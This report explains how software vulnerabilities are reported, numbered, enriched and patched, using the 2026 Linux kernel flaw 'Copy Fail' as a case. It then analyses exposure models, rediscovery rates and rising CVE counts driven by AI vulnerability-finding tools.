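# Software vulnerability backlogs and AI-written exploits: how triage capacity affects the risk

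## How a software flaw is reported, numbered, analysed and fixed

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid, such as reading another person's files or taking control of a machine. A bug with no effect on security should not count as a vulnerability under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern how vulnerabilities are numbered internationally. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a patch is publicly available.

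After a vulnerability is discovered, several organisations handle it before users' machines are protected. Someone has to check the report, write a fix, give the flaw a number, describe it in public databases and install the patch. Most of these steps developed to handle the number of reports that human researchers could produce. AI models can now find vulnerabilities and write exploits in bulk. Where the later steps do not speed up too, flaws that someone has already found stay exploitable for longer.

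Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that became public in April 2026, went through all of these stages, and dated records exist for most of them. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs a large share of the world's servers. The flaw had existed since 2017 and let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full administrator control.

### From the finder to the fix

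Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori found Copy Fail using Xint Code, the firm's AI tool for analysing source code, according to CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). CERT/CC is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps finders and vendors handle reports. The scan took about an hour, according to Xint Code, and found other serious bugs that were still private when Copy Fail became public.

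Finders usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the vendor privately and publish after a fix or an agreed time. The CVE Program lists common elements of such policies, including an embargo while the vendor works on the fix and a jointly chosen publication date, but does not require any particular one. Choosing whom to tell can also be difficult. In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (2026), a thread on a public security mailing list, one critic of the kernel's procedure called this choice the reporter's first hurdle. The kernel's documentation suggests that finders write to the maintainer of the affected part first and copy in the kernel security team.

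The next step is triage, which means checking whether the reported flaw is real, new and serious, and deciding its place in the queue. In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, signing as Greg KH (2026), wrote that the kernel's security team triages the report, brings in the responsible developer and gets a fix into the main version of the kernel as soon as possible. The team's role ends there, and it makes no announcements to anyone. It has worked this way for most of the time since it began in 2005. When asked whether the Copy Fail report had come with a working exploit, Greg KH could not remember, because that was "months and hundreds, if not thousands, of reports ago".

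Kernel developers committed the fix on 1 April 2026, according to *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026), an advisory by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions. Most users get their kernel from a distribution such as Ubuntu, Red Hat or SUSE, and must wait for its staff to adapt the fix to the versions they support, test it and release it as a package. "Patch" can therefore mean either the corrected source code or the installable update, which can come weeks later.

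### The number and the record

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is a public entry with a unique number for one vulnerability. The number makes it clear when a vendor's notice, a scanner's results and a newspaper article refer to the same flaw. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sponsors the scheme, and the non-profit MITRE maintains it on CISA's behalf, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

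MITRE leaves most numbering to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that may assign numbers within an agreed scope. Many are software makers covering their own products; others are research firms, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) counted 506 CNAs in February 2026. The CNA whose scope fits best, usually the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the maker has no CNA, the request typically goes to MITRE, a CNA of last resort. Because CNAs of last resort have broad scopes and can face large volumes of requests, the CVE Program lets them skip some steps, such as notifying a supplier that is not itself a CNA.

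A number starts out as "reserved", which means it exists but its public entry is still empty. It becomes "published" once the CNA fills in the details, or "rejected" if the assignment was a mistake or a duplicate. The Linux kernel project has its own CNA, so Copy Fail did not have to wait for MITRE. According to the copy of the record at GCVE (2026), a European vulnerability database, the project reserved the number on 9 March and published the record on 22 April, three weeks after the fix.

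That first record was correct but easy to overlook. Its description was the developer's note on the code change, and it had no severity score or information about what an attacker could gain. A day later EPSS, an automated forecast of exploitation, estimated a 0.007 per cent chance of attacks within 30 days. The record listed fixed versions for only the three newest lines of the kernel. Links to fixes for older lines followed on 30 April, according to the change history in CVEfeed's *Linux Kernel Incorrect Resource Transfer Between Spheres Vulnerability* (2026). The finders had confirmed the flaw on Red Hat and SUSE systems that ran one of those older lines.

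### The exploit arrives before the packages

Theori published the flaw on 29 April together with a working exploit. On 30 April CERT-EU warned that no distribution had yet shipped a fixed kernel package, although the fix had gone into the main kernel four weeks earlier. It advised administrators to switch off the affected component in the meantime. The Register reported the same day that the major distributions had begun to ship patches.

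Unless someone had used it in an attack before April, Copy Fail was not strictly a zero-day, though some headlines called it one. The corrected source code had been public since April 1, but administrators who relied on Ubuntu's packages still had no fix to install.

The coordination included the kernel developers but not the distributions. People dispute whether the finder or the kernel team was at fault. Greg KH says the team tells nobody about any bug, however dangerous, and that this is a long-standing, documented practice. The critic in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* accepted that this is the process but doubted that it is the best one available. The steps can follow each other much more closely. In *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, Davidson (2025) recounts reporting a flaw in the web framework React on 29 November 2025. The developers released the patch and disclosure together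 on 3 December, and a working exploit began to circulate about 30 hours later.

CERT/CC can bring the parties together when a finder cannot reach a vendor or when one flaw affects many vendors. It joined the Copy Fail case late, notifying 23 vendors and projects on 6 May and publishing its note two days later. By then, only five of the 23 had a known status. SUSE, for example, stated that its customers had received updates. The other 18, including Red Hat, Debian, Ubuntu and Microsoft, were listed as "Unknown", meaning that CERT/CC had no statement from them, though they may have had a patch.

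### Analysis at NIST

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is a separate database from the CVE list. NIST, the US standards institute, runs it, and contractors do the analysis. NIST's system copies each new CVE record automatically within about an hour of publication, and for Copy Fail the time stamps are 08:15 for the record and 09:16 for the copy. Analysts then add information to the copy, a process called enrichment. Three kinds of data matter most to users:

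- **Severity.** The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns the main characteristics of a flaw into a number from 0 to 10, as NIST's *National Vulnerability Database* explains. Copy Fail has 7.8, which counts as "high".
- **Type of flaw.** The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a list of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. Copy Fail is an instance of CWE-669, "incorrect resource transfer between spheres".
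- **Affected products.** The Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) is a standard set of product names. A scanner compares them with the software installed on a machine to see which CVE records apply to it.

NIST is no longer the only supplier of such data. The kernel's CNA added CPE names for the kernel to the record on the first day and the severity score on 27 April. CISA, which has run its own enrichment programme since 2024, added the CWE entry on 29 April. On 30 April, when the exploit was already public, NVD's *CVE-2026-31431 Detail* still carried the notice "NVD assessment not yet provided".

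NIST first analysed the flaw on 1 May, then kept adding affected products to the entry, because many contain the Linux kernel. According to the change history at CVEfeed, it added Red Hat products on 4 May, many SUSE products on 7 May, and Arista network equipment and Siemens industrial controllers on 12 May. For three of the Siemens controllers, the entry gave the first affected version but no fixed version.

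Sources can also differ on which versions are at risk. The CVE record and the NVD start the affected range at kernel version 4.14, while CERT/CC starts it at 4.17, so whether a machine running 4.15 is listed as affected depends on the source.

### Installing the patch

Whoever runs the software carries out the last step. A large organisation scans its machines, compares the results with the published records, decides which flaws are urgent and installs the updates. It often tests the updates first, and kernel updates often require a restart.

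A flaw's listing in the KEV catalog, CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, is a strong sign of urgency. Akhoundali and colleagues counted 1,513 entries in February 2026, compared with 332,207 CVE records in total. US federal civilian agencies have to deal with a listed flaw by a set date, generally within two weeks. CISA added Copy Fail on 1 May with a deadline of 15 May, according to *CVE-2026-31431 (GCVE-0-2026-31431)*, the entry kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre. CISA sets no such deadline for other organisations, though many use the list as a guide.

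By about 20 May, CVEfeed had automatically counted 678 public code repositories with exploits for Copy Fail. That figure is too high, because the repositories it displays include detection scripts and at least one project with no visible connection to the flaw. Even so, with so many repositories public, an attacker needed little effort by then to obtain a working exploit.

### Five queues called "the backlog"

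News reports use "the backlog" to mean at least five different queues. Different organisations manage these queues, and a long wait in each has a different effect.

| Queue | Who has to clear it | Effect of a long wait | Copy Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked reports | Maintainers and vendors | Nobody starts on a fix | Fix in the main kernel on 1 April |
| Undisclosed findings | Finders, and vendors during an embargo | Users cannot act, and someone else may find the same flaw | Public on 29 April; other bugs from the same scan still private |
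| CVE requests | CNAs, with MITRE as last resort | The flaw has no common name for databases and scanners to use | Record published three weeks after the fix |
| Records awaiting NVD enrichment | NIST | Users must judge severity and affected products from other sources | First analysis nine days after the record |
| Patches not installed | Everyone who runs the software | Machines stay open to attack | Federal deadline on 15 May |

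A flaw can be in more than one of these queues at once. A bug from Theori's scan, for example, might be both an undisclosed finding and an unchecked report on a maintainer's list. Clearing one queue can also lengthen another, as when a company sends maintainers a thousand private findings in a week. Outsiders can count the records awaiting enrichment because NIST publishes the status of each, but they can count undisclosed findings only if the finders release a figure.

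The NVD queue, which gets much of the attention, held more than 27,000 records by the end of 2025. A longer queue does not by itself mean later fixes, because a vendor does not need NIST's analysis to write a fix. According to NVD, analysis begins only after a CNA has assigned and published the CVE number. A fix often exists by then, and Copy Fail's was 30 days old when NIST completed its first analysis of the flaw.

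Slow enrichment can delay the installation of fixes. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that without prompt enrichment, users have to analyse vulnerabilities themselves or turn to other sources, such as commercial products. It judged that this makes critical flaws more likely to stay unpatched. The effect on a particular user depends on where their tools get their data. The scanner maker Rapid7's entry for Copy Fail on Red Hat systems (*Red Hat*, 2026) dates from 5 May, one day after NIST added Red Hat's product names. However, the entry refers to several advisories, so Rapid7 may have been waiting for Red Hat rather than NIST.

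## Estimating the danger from exploits, unpatched systems and time

A working exploit for Copy Fail does nothing to a machine that runs other software, or to a Linux server whose administrator has already installed the fixed kernel. Much of the debate about AI-written exploits starts from this point. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An exploit can harm only systems that run the flawed software.
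2. Each of those systems stays at risk until someone installs the patch, removes the software or blocks the attack in another way.
3. Nothing happens unless an attacker has a working exploit and wants to use it.
4. The danger from a flaw is therefore a product of what attackers are able to do, how many systems are exposed and how long they stay exposed.
5. AI can quickly increase what attackers are able to do. The number of exposed systems and the time they stay exposed depend on how fast vendors and administrators work.

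These factors multiply, so the danger is small if any of them is near zero. An exploit for a program that nobody runs is harmless, and so is a flaw on a million machines if nobody can exploit it.

Eric Rescorla made an early version of the argument in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which he presented at a workshop in May 2004 and published in a journal in 2005. In his account, the rate of break-ins depends on attackers' interest in a flaw and on the number of machines that still have it, and the total harm roughly follows the total number of break-ins over time. Lohn and Jackson (2022) quantified the race between patches and exploits in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (May 2025), Lohn collected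 the arguments that attackers or defenders have the advantage and considered how advances in AI might change them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) covers "trailing-edge" organisations, whose defences lag behind those of others.

In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, deSouza (2026), expects AI to make code harder to exploit eventually, but warns of a "critical window of risk" while attackers use AI against software that nobody has hardened yet. Google sells the kind of tools the post recommends, so it has a commercial interest in the warning. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, argues that finding a flaw is valuable to defenders only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it.

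### A worked example

The following example is illustrative and uses round numbers, not measurements. Suppose that N systems run a flawed program. Once a patch is available, administrators patch half of the remaining systems every h days. An exploit appears d days after the patch. Each day that one unpatched system spends within reach of the exploit counts as one exposed system-day. The total is:

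Exposed system-days = N × (h / ln 2) × 2^(−d/h)

The formula multiplies the number of systems still unpatched when the exploit appears, N × 2^(−d/h), by the average time they remain unpatched after that, h / ln 2 days, which is about 1.44 times the half-life h. With 100,000 systems, a half-life of 30 days and an exploit on day 30, half the systems are still unpatched and remain so for another 43 days on average. This gives about 2.16 million system-days.

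If AI shortens the wait for an exploit from 30 days to one, the totals change as follows:

| Patching half-life | Exploit after 30 days | Exploit after 1 day | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 11,000 | 628,000 | 56 times |
| 30 days | 2.16 million | 4.23 million | 1.95 times |
| 100 days | 11.7 million | 14.3 million | 1.22 times |

Organisations that patch quickly have far less exposure in both columns, but the faster exploit increases their exposure by the largest proportion, because they used to finish most of their patching before any exploit existed. Slow organisations see little relative change because most of their systems were still unpatched when the slower exploits arrived. A patching half-life of 30 days leaves about 190 times as much exposure as a half-life of 5 days with the slow exploit, and about seven times as much with the fast one.

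In this example, patching twice as fast makes up for the faster exploit. If the exploit comes after one day, a half-life of 15 days gives about 2.07 million system-days, slightly less than a half-life of 30 days gave with the slower exploit.

Time in the formula starts when users can install the patch, not when developers publish the corrected source code. For Copy Fail, d was therefore close to zero, and negative for users of some distributions.

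A constant half-life also underestimates how long the slowest systems stay unpatched. With a half-life of 30 days, only about 22 of the 100,000 systems would remain unpatched after a year. In practice, some systems never get a patch. If 5 per cent never did, those 5,000 systems alone would add 1.8 million system-days every year, however quickly the rest were patched.

### A model with measured delays

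In a technical paper with the same title as the CSET brief, Lohn and Jackson (2022) replaced the round numbers with delays from earlier studies. They modelled the minority of flaws, about 22 per cent, that become public before a patch exists. Their calculation has three parts:

- **Writing the patch.** Developers tend to fix a flaw soon after it becomes public or else leave it for a long time. A Weibull distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, fits this pattern.
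- **Installing the patch.** The number of unpatched systems falls exponentially, as in the worked example, with a half-life of about 100 days.
- **Writing the exploit.** About half of the flaws have an exploit within 50 days. The share then rises more slowly and never reaches 100 per cent.

The share of systems that attackers can exploit is the chance that a system is unpatched multiplied by the chance that an exploit exists. This share peaks at 41 per cent after 55 days and is still 8.5 per cent after a year.

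Lohn and Jackson then varied the delays. If exploits appeared instantly, 60 per cent more systems would be exploitable on day 100 than in the basic model. If AI also wrote patches instantly, the increase would still be 30 per cent, because people would install the patches as slowly as before. Instant patch-writing alone would lower the peak by about 13 per cent, while installing patches five times faster would lower it by about 25 per cent. They also say faster installation would reduce the number of exposed computers on day 100 by "400 percent". A fall cannot exceed 100 per cent, so they presumably mean that exposure would be about five times as high without the improvement.

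These results support the argument's emphasis on installation, though the inputs are old. The half-life comes from a 2015 study of patching, and Lohn and Jackson note that adoption has been getting faster. They also treat the delays as independent, although flaws that are quick to exploit may also be quick to patch. deSouza wrote in April 2026 that the gap between disclosure and exploitation had "already largely vanished". If so, the version of the model with instant exploits is now more realistic than the basic one.

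### Whether finding flaws shrinks the stock

Everything so far concerns a single known flaw. The vulnerability stock is the total of all flaws, known or unknown, in software in use. If defenders could use AI to find and fix most of these flaws, attackers would have fewer to exploit. Whether they can depends on how large the stock is compared with the rate at which people find flaws, and researchers have disagreed about this for more than 20 years.

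Rescorla doubted that the search was doing measurable good. When a well-meaning finder reports a flaw and the vendor publishes a fix, attackers learn of the flaw too and use it against everyone who has not yet patched. Call the cost of these attacks C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet, there may be no attacks at all. But if an attacker later finds the same flaw, there is first a period of secret attacks, with cost C_priv, and then the public phase as well. With p as the probability that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, reporting it reduces the expected harm only if:

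p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks do a quarter as much harm as public ones, for example, p must be above 80 per cent. If the stock is very large and finders come across flaws in random order, p is close to zero and reporting does more harm than good.

To estimate p, Rescorla used May 2003 data from ICAT, the forerunner of the NVD. If finders were using up the stock of flaws, they should find fewer new ones in a release as it ages. Rescorla found no significant fall for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When Rescorla grouped the flaws by the year they entered the software, the number of new finds fell clearly only for flaws from 1999. Even with the whole data set and assumptions that favoured depletion, the estimated half-life of a flaw was about 2.5 years. Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort going into finding flaws,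 and suggested moving some of that effort to patching and recovery.

Other specialists objected within weeks. In a June 2004 mailing-list thread named after the paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Thor Lancelot Simon wrote that, in Simon's experience, different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that this was an open question that had not received enough study. Another contributor pointed out that a self-spreading program could attack a flaw nobody else knew about, before anyone had a fix or even a workaround. In Rescorla's terms, that would make C_priv very large and reporting worthwhile at a much lower p.

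*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) gave a more detailed answer. ICAT did not reliably show when a flaw had entered a program, so Ozment and Schechter worked this out from the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security a high priority. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years, of which 87 were already in the code when the study began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. One of the seven statistical models they tried fitted the data well. It estimated that 67.6 per cent of the old flaws had been found by the end of the study, and that the expected rate of reports had fallen from one every 20 days to about one every 42.

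So the number of old flaws in OpenBSD fell, but slowly. Half of the old flaws that were found took at least 2.6 years to be found. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated a faster decline, but Ozment later corrected the estimate using the larger data set. The other 53 of the 140 flaws came from code added or changed during the study. The total number of flaws in a program can therefore stay the same even as old ones are removed.

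Fewer reports can mean that fewer flaws remain or that fewer people are looking. Neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could tell which from their data, because they could not measure the effort that finders put in. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and at the web server project Tomcat, the number of people committing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Fix counts may therefore partly reflect how many people are at work.

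Later studies favour Ozment and Schechter's view for well-maintained programs. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became more secure with time, although today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors did. Software in general does not seem to show the same improvement. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* reported no significant rise or fall in security bugs across projects, though some projects had strong trends up or down.

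All of this evidence comes from a time when people did most of the searching, with simpler tools. An estimate that finders have reported two thirds of the flaws covers only flaws that the methods of the time could find. People missed the kernel flaw Copy Fail for about nine years before an AI tool found it, so they had evidently not found all of the kernel's flaws.

More search effort could also empty the stock of flaws faster. If a flaw has a half-life of 2.5 years under human search, and ten times the effort finds flaws ten times as fast, the half-life drops to three months. This is probably too optimistic, since the remaining flaws tend to be harder to find. A flaw also leaves the stock only when users install the fix, so an organisation that takes months to install patches gains little from the faster search in the meantime.

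### How often two finders hit on the same flaw

Two 2017 studies estimated Rescorla's p, usually called the rediscovery or collision rate. Their immediate purpose was to inform a debate about whether governments should keep flaws secret for espionage or report them to vendors.

For the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied records of more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They checked how many of the underlying flaws had since become public through someone else. The median share was 0.87 per cent over 90 days and 5.76 per cent over one year. Over the full 14 years, the share was 40 per cent. An exploit and its underlying flaw survived for 6.9 years on average before the flaw became publicly known.

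In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied more than 2,600 vulnerabilities from the bug trackers of vendors and open-source projects. The vulnerabilities were in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a rediscovery when two parties reported the same flaw. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7 per cent, with 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

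These figures come from the October 2017 revision. The July version had higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, and suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected each year. Herr and colleagues later found that many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice. They removed those duplicates and dropped the section on government flaws. The one-third estimate remains in the original version's abstract, but the revised paper does not support it.

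The two studies measured different things, which explains part of the gap. People who hunt for bug bounties often search the same popular programs and report to the same vendor. A private group selling exploits may look elsewhere and use other methods. In a conference talk on the RAND study, Ablon cautioned that it compared private data with public data, that comparing several private collections would have been better, and that the results apply only to similar data sets. The RAND figures would miss any rediscovery by a second attacker who also kept quiet. The bug trackers also undercount rediscoveries, because people have little reason to report a flaw that the vendor has already fixed.

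As Ablon and Bogart explain, a low collision rate can mean that flaws are plentiful, so that two people rarely pick the same one, or that they are very hard to find, or both. The rate alone therefore does not show how large the stock is. If flaws are plentiful, fixing one protects users only a little, because an attacker can look for another, but if they are scarce and hard to find, each fix may remove one that the attacker would struggle to replace. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that if rediscovery is rare enough and a flaw lives long enough, officials acting in good faith under the US government's procedure for handling such flaws would rarely vote to share it.

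If people found flaws at random, the rediscovery rate would limit how large the stock of flaws could be. The chance of rediscovering a flaw could not exceed the share of all flaws that anyone ever finds, so a rate of 12.7 per cent would mean that finders eventually reach at least an eighth of them. But some flaws are much easier to find than others. Most duplicates could come from a small, obvious group while many obscure flaws stayed hidden, which Rescorla thought was more realistic.

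AI may change the collision rate. The RAND figure was low, possibly because attackers and public researchers used different techniques. If both sides now run similar models on the same source code, they will probably find more of the same flaws. Keeping a flaw unreported or leaving a report unread in a maintainer's inbox would then be riskier than the 2017 rates imply.

### How patching speed changes the value of a report

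Rescorla noted that wider use of automatic patching would lower C_pub and make reporting more attractive. The worked example shows how large this effect can be, using the fast exploit, which arrives one day after the patch, and measuring harm in exposed system-days. If the flaw went unreported and an attacker who rediscovered it could attack all 100,000 systems for 30 days before anyone noticed, that would add 3 million system-days of secret exposure.

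With a patching half-life of 30 days, reporting the flaw then reduces expected exposure only if the chance of rediscovery is above about 59 per cent. With a half-life of 5 days, the threshold is about 17 per cent, which is lower than the rate Herr and colleagues found for Android but well above RAND's annual figure.

The result is sensitive to the assumed harm from secret attacks. Rescorla expected them to do much less harm than public ones, because few attackers know of the flaw and heavy use would reveal it. If secret attacks do a tenth of the harm assumed here, the thresholds rise to about 93 and 68 per cent, and the published rediscovery rates are all well below both. However, those rates leave out rediscoveries by attackers who stayed silent, and they date from before AI models could search code at scale. The calculation also looks at one flaw at a time, so it omits the long-term benefit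 of a smaller stock of flaws.

### Faster discovery and more creative discovery

Lohn and Jackson asked what kind of AI progress in finding flaws would help defenders. Earlier research had shown that the rate of new finds in a program falls over time following a power law, R = C × t^(−α), where C is the initial rate and α describes how quickly the rate falls. α is between 2 and 4 for basic fuzzing, a simple form of automated testing, and about 0.4 for the combined finders in a bug bounty programme.

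The behaviour changes when α crosses 1. Above 1, the search finds a limited number of flaws and then practically stops. Below 1, the total keeps growing for as long as the search continues. Putting the figures from Lohn and Jackson's technical paper into the formula gives roughly these numbers of finds for one program:

| Searcher | First year | First ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Basic fuzzing | 40 | 40 |
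| Human bug bounty finders | 100 | 400 |
| AI like the human finders but ten times faster | 400 | 1,700 |
| AI with the same initial rate but a tenth of the α | 270 | 2,500 |

A searcher that finds flaws quickly but soon stops finding new ones is good for defence, because a vendor can run it before release and leave little for attackers to find with the same tool. Lohn and Jackson worried more about a "creative" searcher, one with a low α. It would keep finding flaws for years after release, and each would need a fix that users would have to install. They therefore advised developers to aim for speed and avoid creativity.

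The weak point in that advice is that a flaw a defender's AI does not look for is still in the software, and an attacker with a similar AI can find it. The harm in their scenario comes from fixing and patching flaws more slowly than they are found, so more capacity at those stages would also reduce it. Creative searchers already exist, as the discovery of Copy Fail suggests. Early evidence is better than the model would suggest. Mosk found no increase in attacks on the additional flaws disclosed by large firms with early access to an advanced Anthropic model.

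### What the formula leaves out

An attacker may need only one way in, which a count of system-days for a single flaw does not capture. Rescorla cites a theoretical argument by Ross Anderson that a large number of obscure flaws favours the attacker, because finding any one of them is much easier than finding them all. Suppose that on a given day a system has a 2 per cent chance of being open to attack through each of several unrelated flaws. With 10 such flaws, the chance that at least one is open is 18 per cent. With 100 it is 87 per cent, and removing half of those flaws only lowers it to 64 per cent. This matters for AI-written exploits because AI increases the number of usable exploits as well as the speed at which they appear. deSouza is most concerned about the number that organisations will face at once, and adds that AI agents can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

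The number of systems can also be a poor guide to harm. The formula gives 100,000 home computers 2,000 times the weight of 50 controllers in a power grid. A better estimate would weight each system by the damage that a break-in could cause. Rescorla expected attackers to target valuable machines first and their owners to patch them sooner, but noted that even these often take days or weeks to patch. Some important equipment takes longer still. For medical devices and industrial control systems, deSouza recommends other protective measures when patching is not feasible. The half-life of such a system has no upper limit, so a rare product can remain a target long after most users of common software have updated.

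If attackers start using a flaw z days before there is a patch (a zero-day), those days add N × z to the exposure, however quickly organisations patch afterwards. Mosk cites a median of nine days between the detection of such an attack and the patch. In the example, nine days would add 900,000 system-days, which is more than all the later exposure of organisations with a 5-day half-life. Ablon and Bogart write that attackers use zero-days against organisations that keep up with their patches, since older flaws are enough for the rest. Before a patch is available, administrators can still reduce N, for instance by disconnecting a system or switching off the flawed component, as CERT-EU advised for Copy Fail.

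A large stock of vulnerabilities does no harm if nobody can exploit them. Ablon and Bogart note that some have no practical use because an attacker cannot reach the flawed code in a helpful way. Lohn and Jackson estimate that about a third of the vulnerabilities in the private collection Ablon and Bogart studied never received an exploit. Counting flaws or database records therefore overstates the immediate danger.

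How far it overstates the danger depends on what attackers can do at the time. Ablon and Bogart found that a flaw that is useless one day may be exploitable the next, and advised attackers' researchers to regularly revisit flaws they had given up on. The private group needed a median of 22 days of skilled work to turn an exploitable flaw into a working exploit, which gave it a reason to leave many flaws alone. That reason weakens when AI can do the work cheaply, and flaws that defenders had safely ignored may then need a patch.

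## Counting reported flaws and the share found by AI

Nobody can count the vulnerability stock directly, so this section counts the CVE records that CNAs publish. CNAs published 109,348 records between 1 January and 5 December 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. The yearly totals below are sums of the monthly figures in *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset that the research group Epoch AI compiles from the CVE Program's list.

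| Year | Published CVE records | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 14,287 | |
| 2021 | 19,862 | +39% |
| 2022 | 24,647 | +24% |
| 2023 | 28,312 | +15% |
| 2024 | 39,718 | +40% |
| 2025 | 47,801 | +20% |
| 2026 to 5 December | 109,348 | +129% |

The figure for 2020 is probably too low. It includes only 621 records for January, perhaps because the dataset leaves out flaws that received their numbers in earlier years. Recent totals are close to other counts. For 2025, Trend Micro (2026) gives 48,185, which is less than 1 per cent higher.

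The count of published CVE records measures incoming work most accurately for NIST, because each record is a new item for it to enrich. About 131 records a day arrived in 2025, and 574 a day in November 2026. The count is less accurate for maintainers, who have usually checked and fixed a flaw before its record appears, and who also spend time on false reports that never lead to a record. It exaggerates the extra work for administrators, since one update can fix hundreds of flaws. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, summarises advice that organisations should expand their patching programmes in line with the software they run, not with CVE counts.

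### Forecasts and conflicting totals

That advice comes from FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, which also publishes a yearly forecast. In February 2026 it predicted a median of 59,427 records for the year, with a 90 per cent interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). In June it raised the estimate to about 66,000. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributed most of the increase to AI tools. The count passed 66,000 in September. At November's pace it would reach about 124,000 by year's end, above the top of FIRST's February interval.

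*CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) predicted a similar total of 65,632. The model assumed that publication would continue much as before, and Gamblin warned that the total could be "materially lower" if two large sources of records slowed down. The model predicted 5,593 records for November, but CNAs published 17,223 that month.

News coverage of a CISA white paper in September included another forecast, of 96,000 records for the year. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, attributes it to the website CVEForecast.org and adds that CNAs had published more than 67,000 records by 18 September. The forecast implied about 280 records a day for the rest of the year, but the actual rate in September was almost 500. The count passed 96,000 around 13 November, yet O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, still gave that number as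 the year-end forecast on 19 November.

The running totals in the press look inconsistent mainly because they refer to different dates. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) and DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) both used NVD data. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported the latest milestone. The last column below shows estimated CVE List totals for the same dates, based on Epoch AI's monthly figures and assuming that records appear evenly through each month.

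| Source | Date in 2026 | Reported total | CVE List estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Next Web | 27 July | 45,207 | 43,400 |
| Mascellino | 18 September | more than 67,000 | 65,900 |
| DefectDojo | 25 October | 88,770 | 85,500 |
| Abdullahi | 18 November | more than 100,000 | 99,200 |

The reported totals are up to about 4 per cent higher than Epoch AI's. Rejected records probably explain much of the gap, because NVD data include them unless an analyst filters them out, while Epoch AI counts only published records. Reserved numbers should not affect the gap, since NIST copies a record only after a CNA has published it. At October's pace, the NVD total would have passed 100,000 around 14 November and the CVE List total about five days later. The CVE List is the better basis for comparisons because it is the original source and keeps published and rejected records apart.

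Sources can give different totals even for a single release. For Microsoft's October 2026 updates, Nair (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes 1411 Security Vulnerabilities And 3 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities In October 2026*, counted 1,411 flaws. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*, counted 1,413, and gHale (2026), in *Patch Tuesday Fixes 1,415 Vulnerabilities*, counted 1,415. These totals agree to within half a per cent, but Nair's count of three zero-days is more doubtful. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, reports only one flaw that attackers had already used and another whose details were public before the patch. Some writers count both kinds as zero-days.

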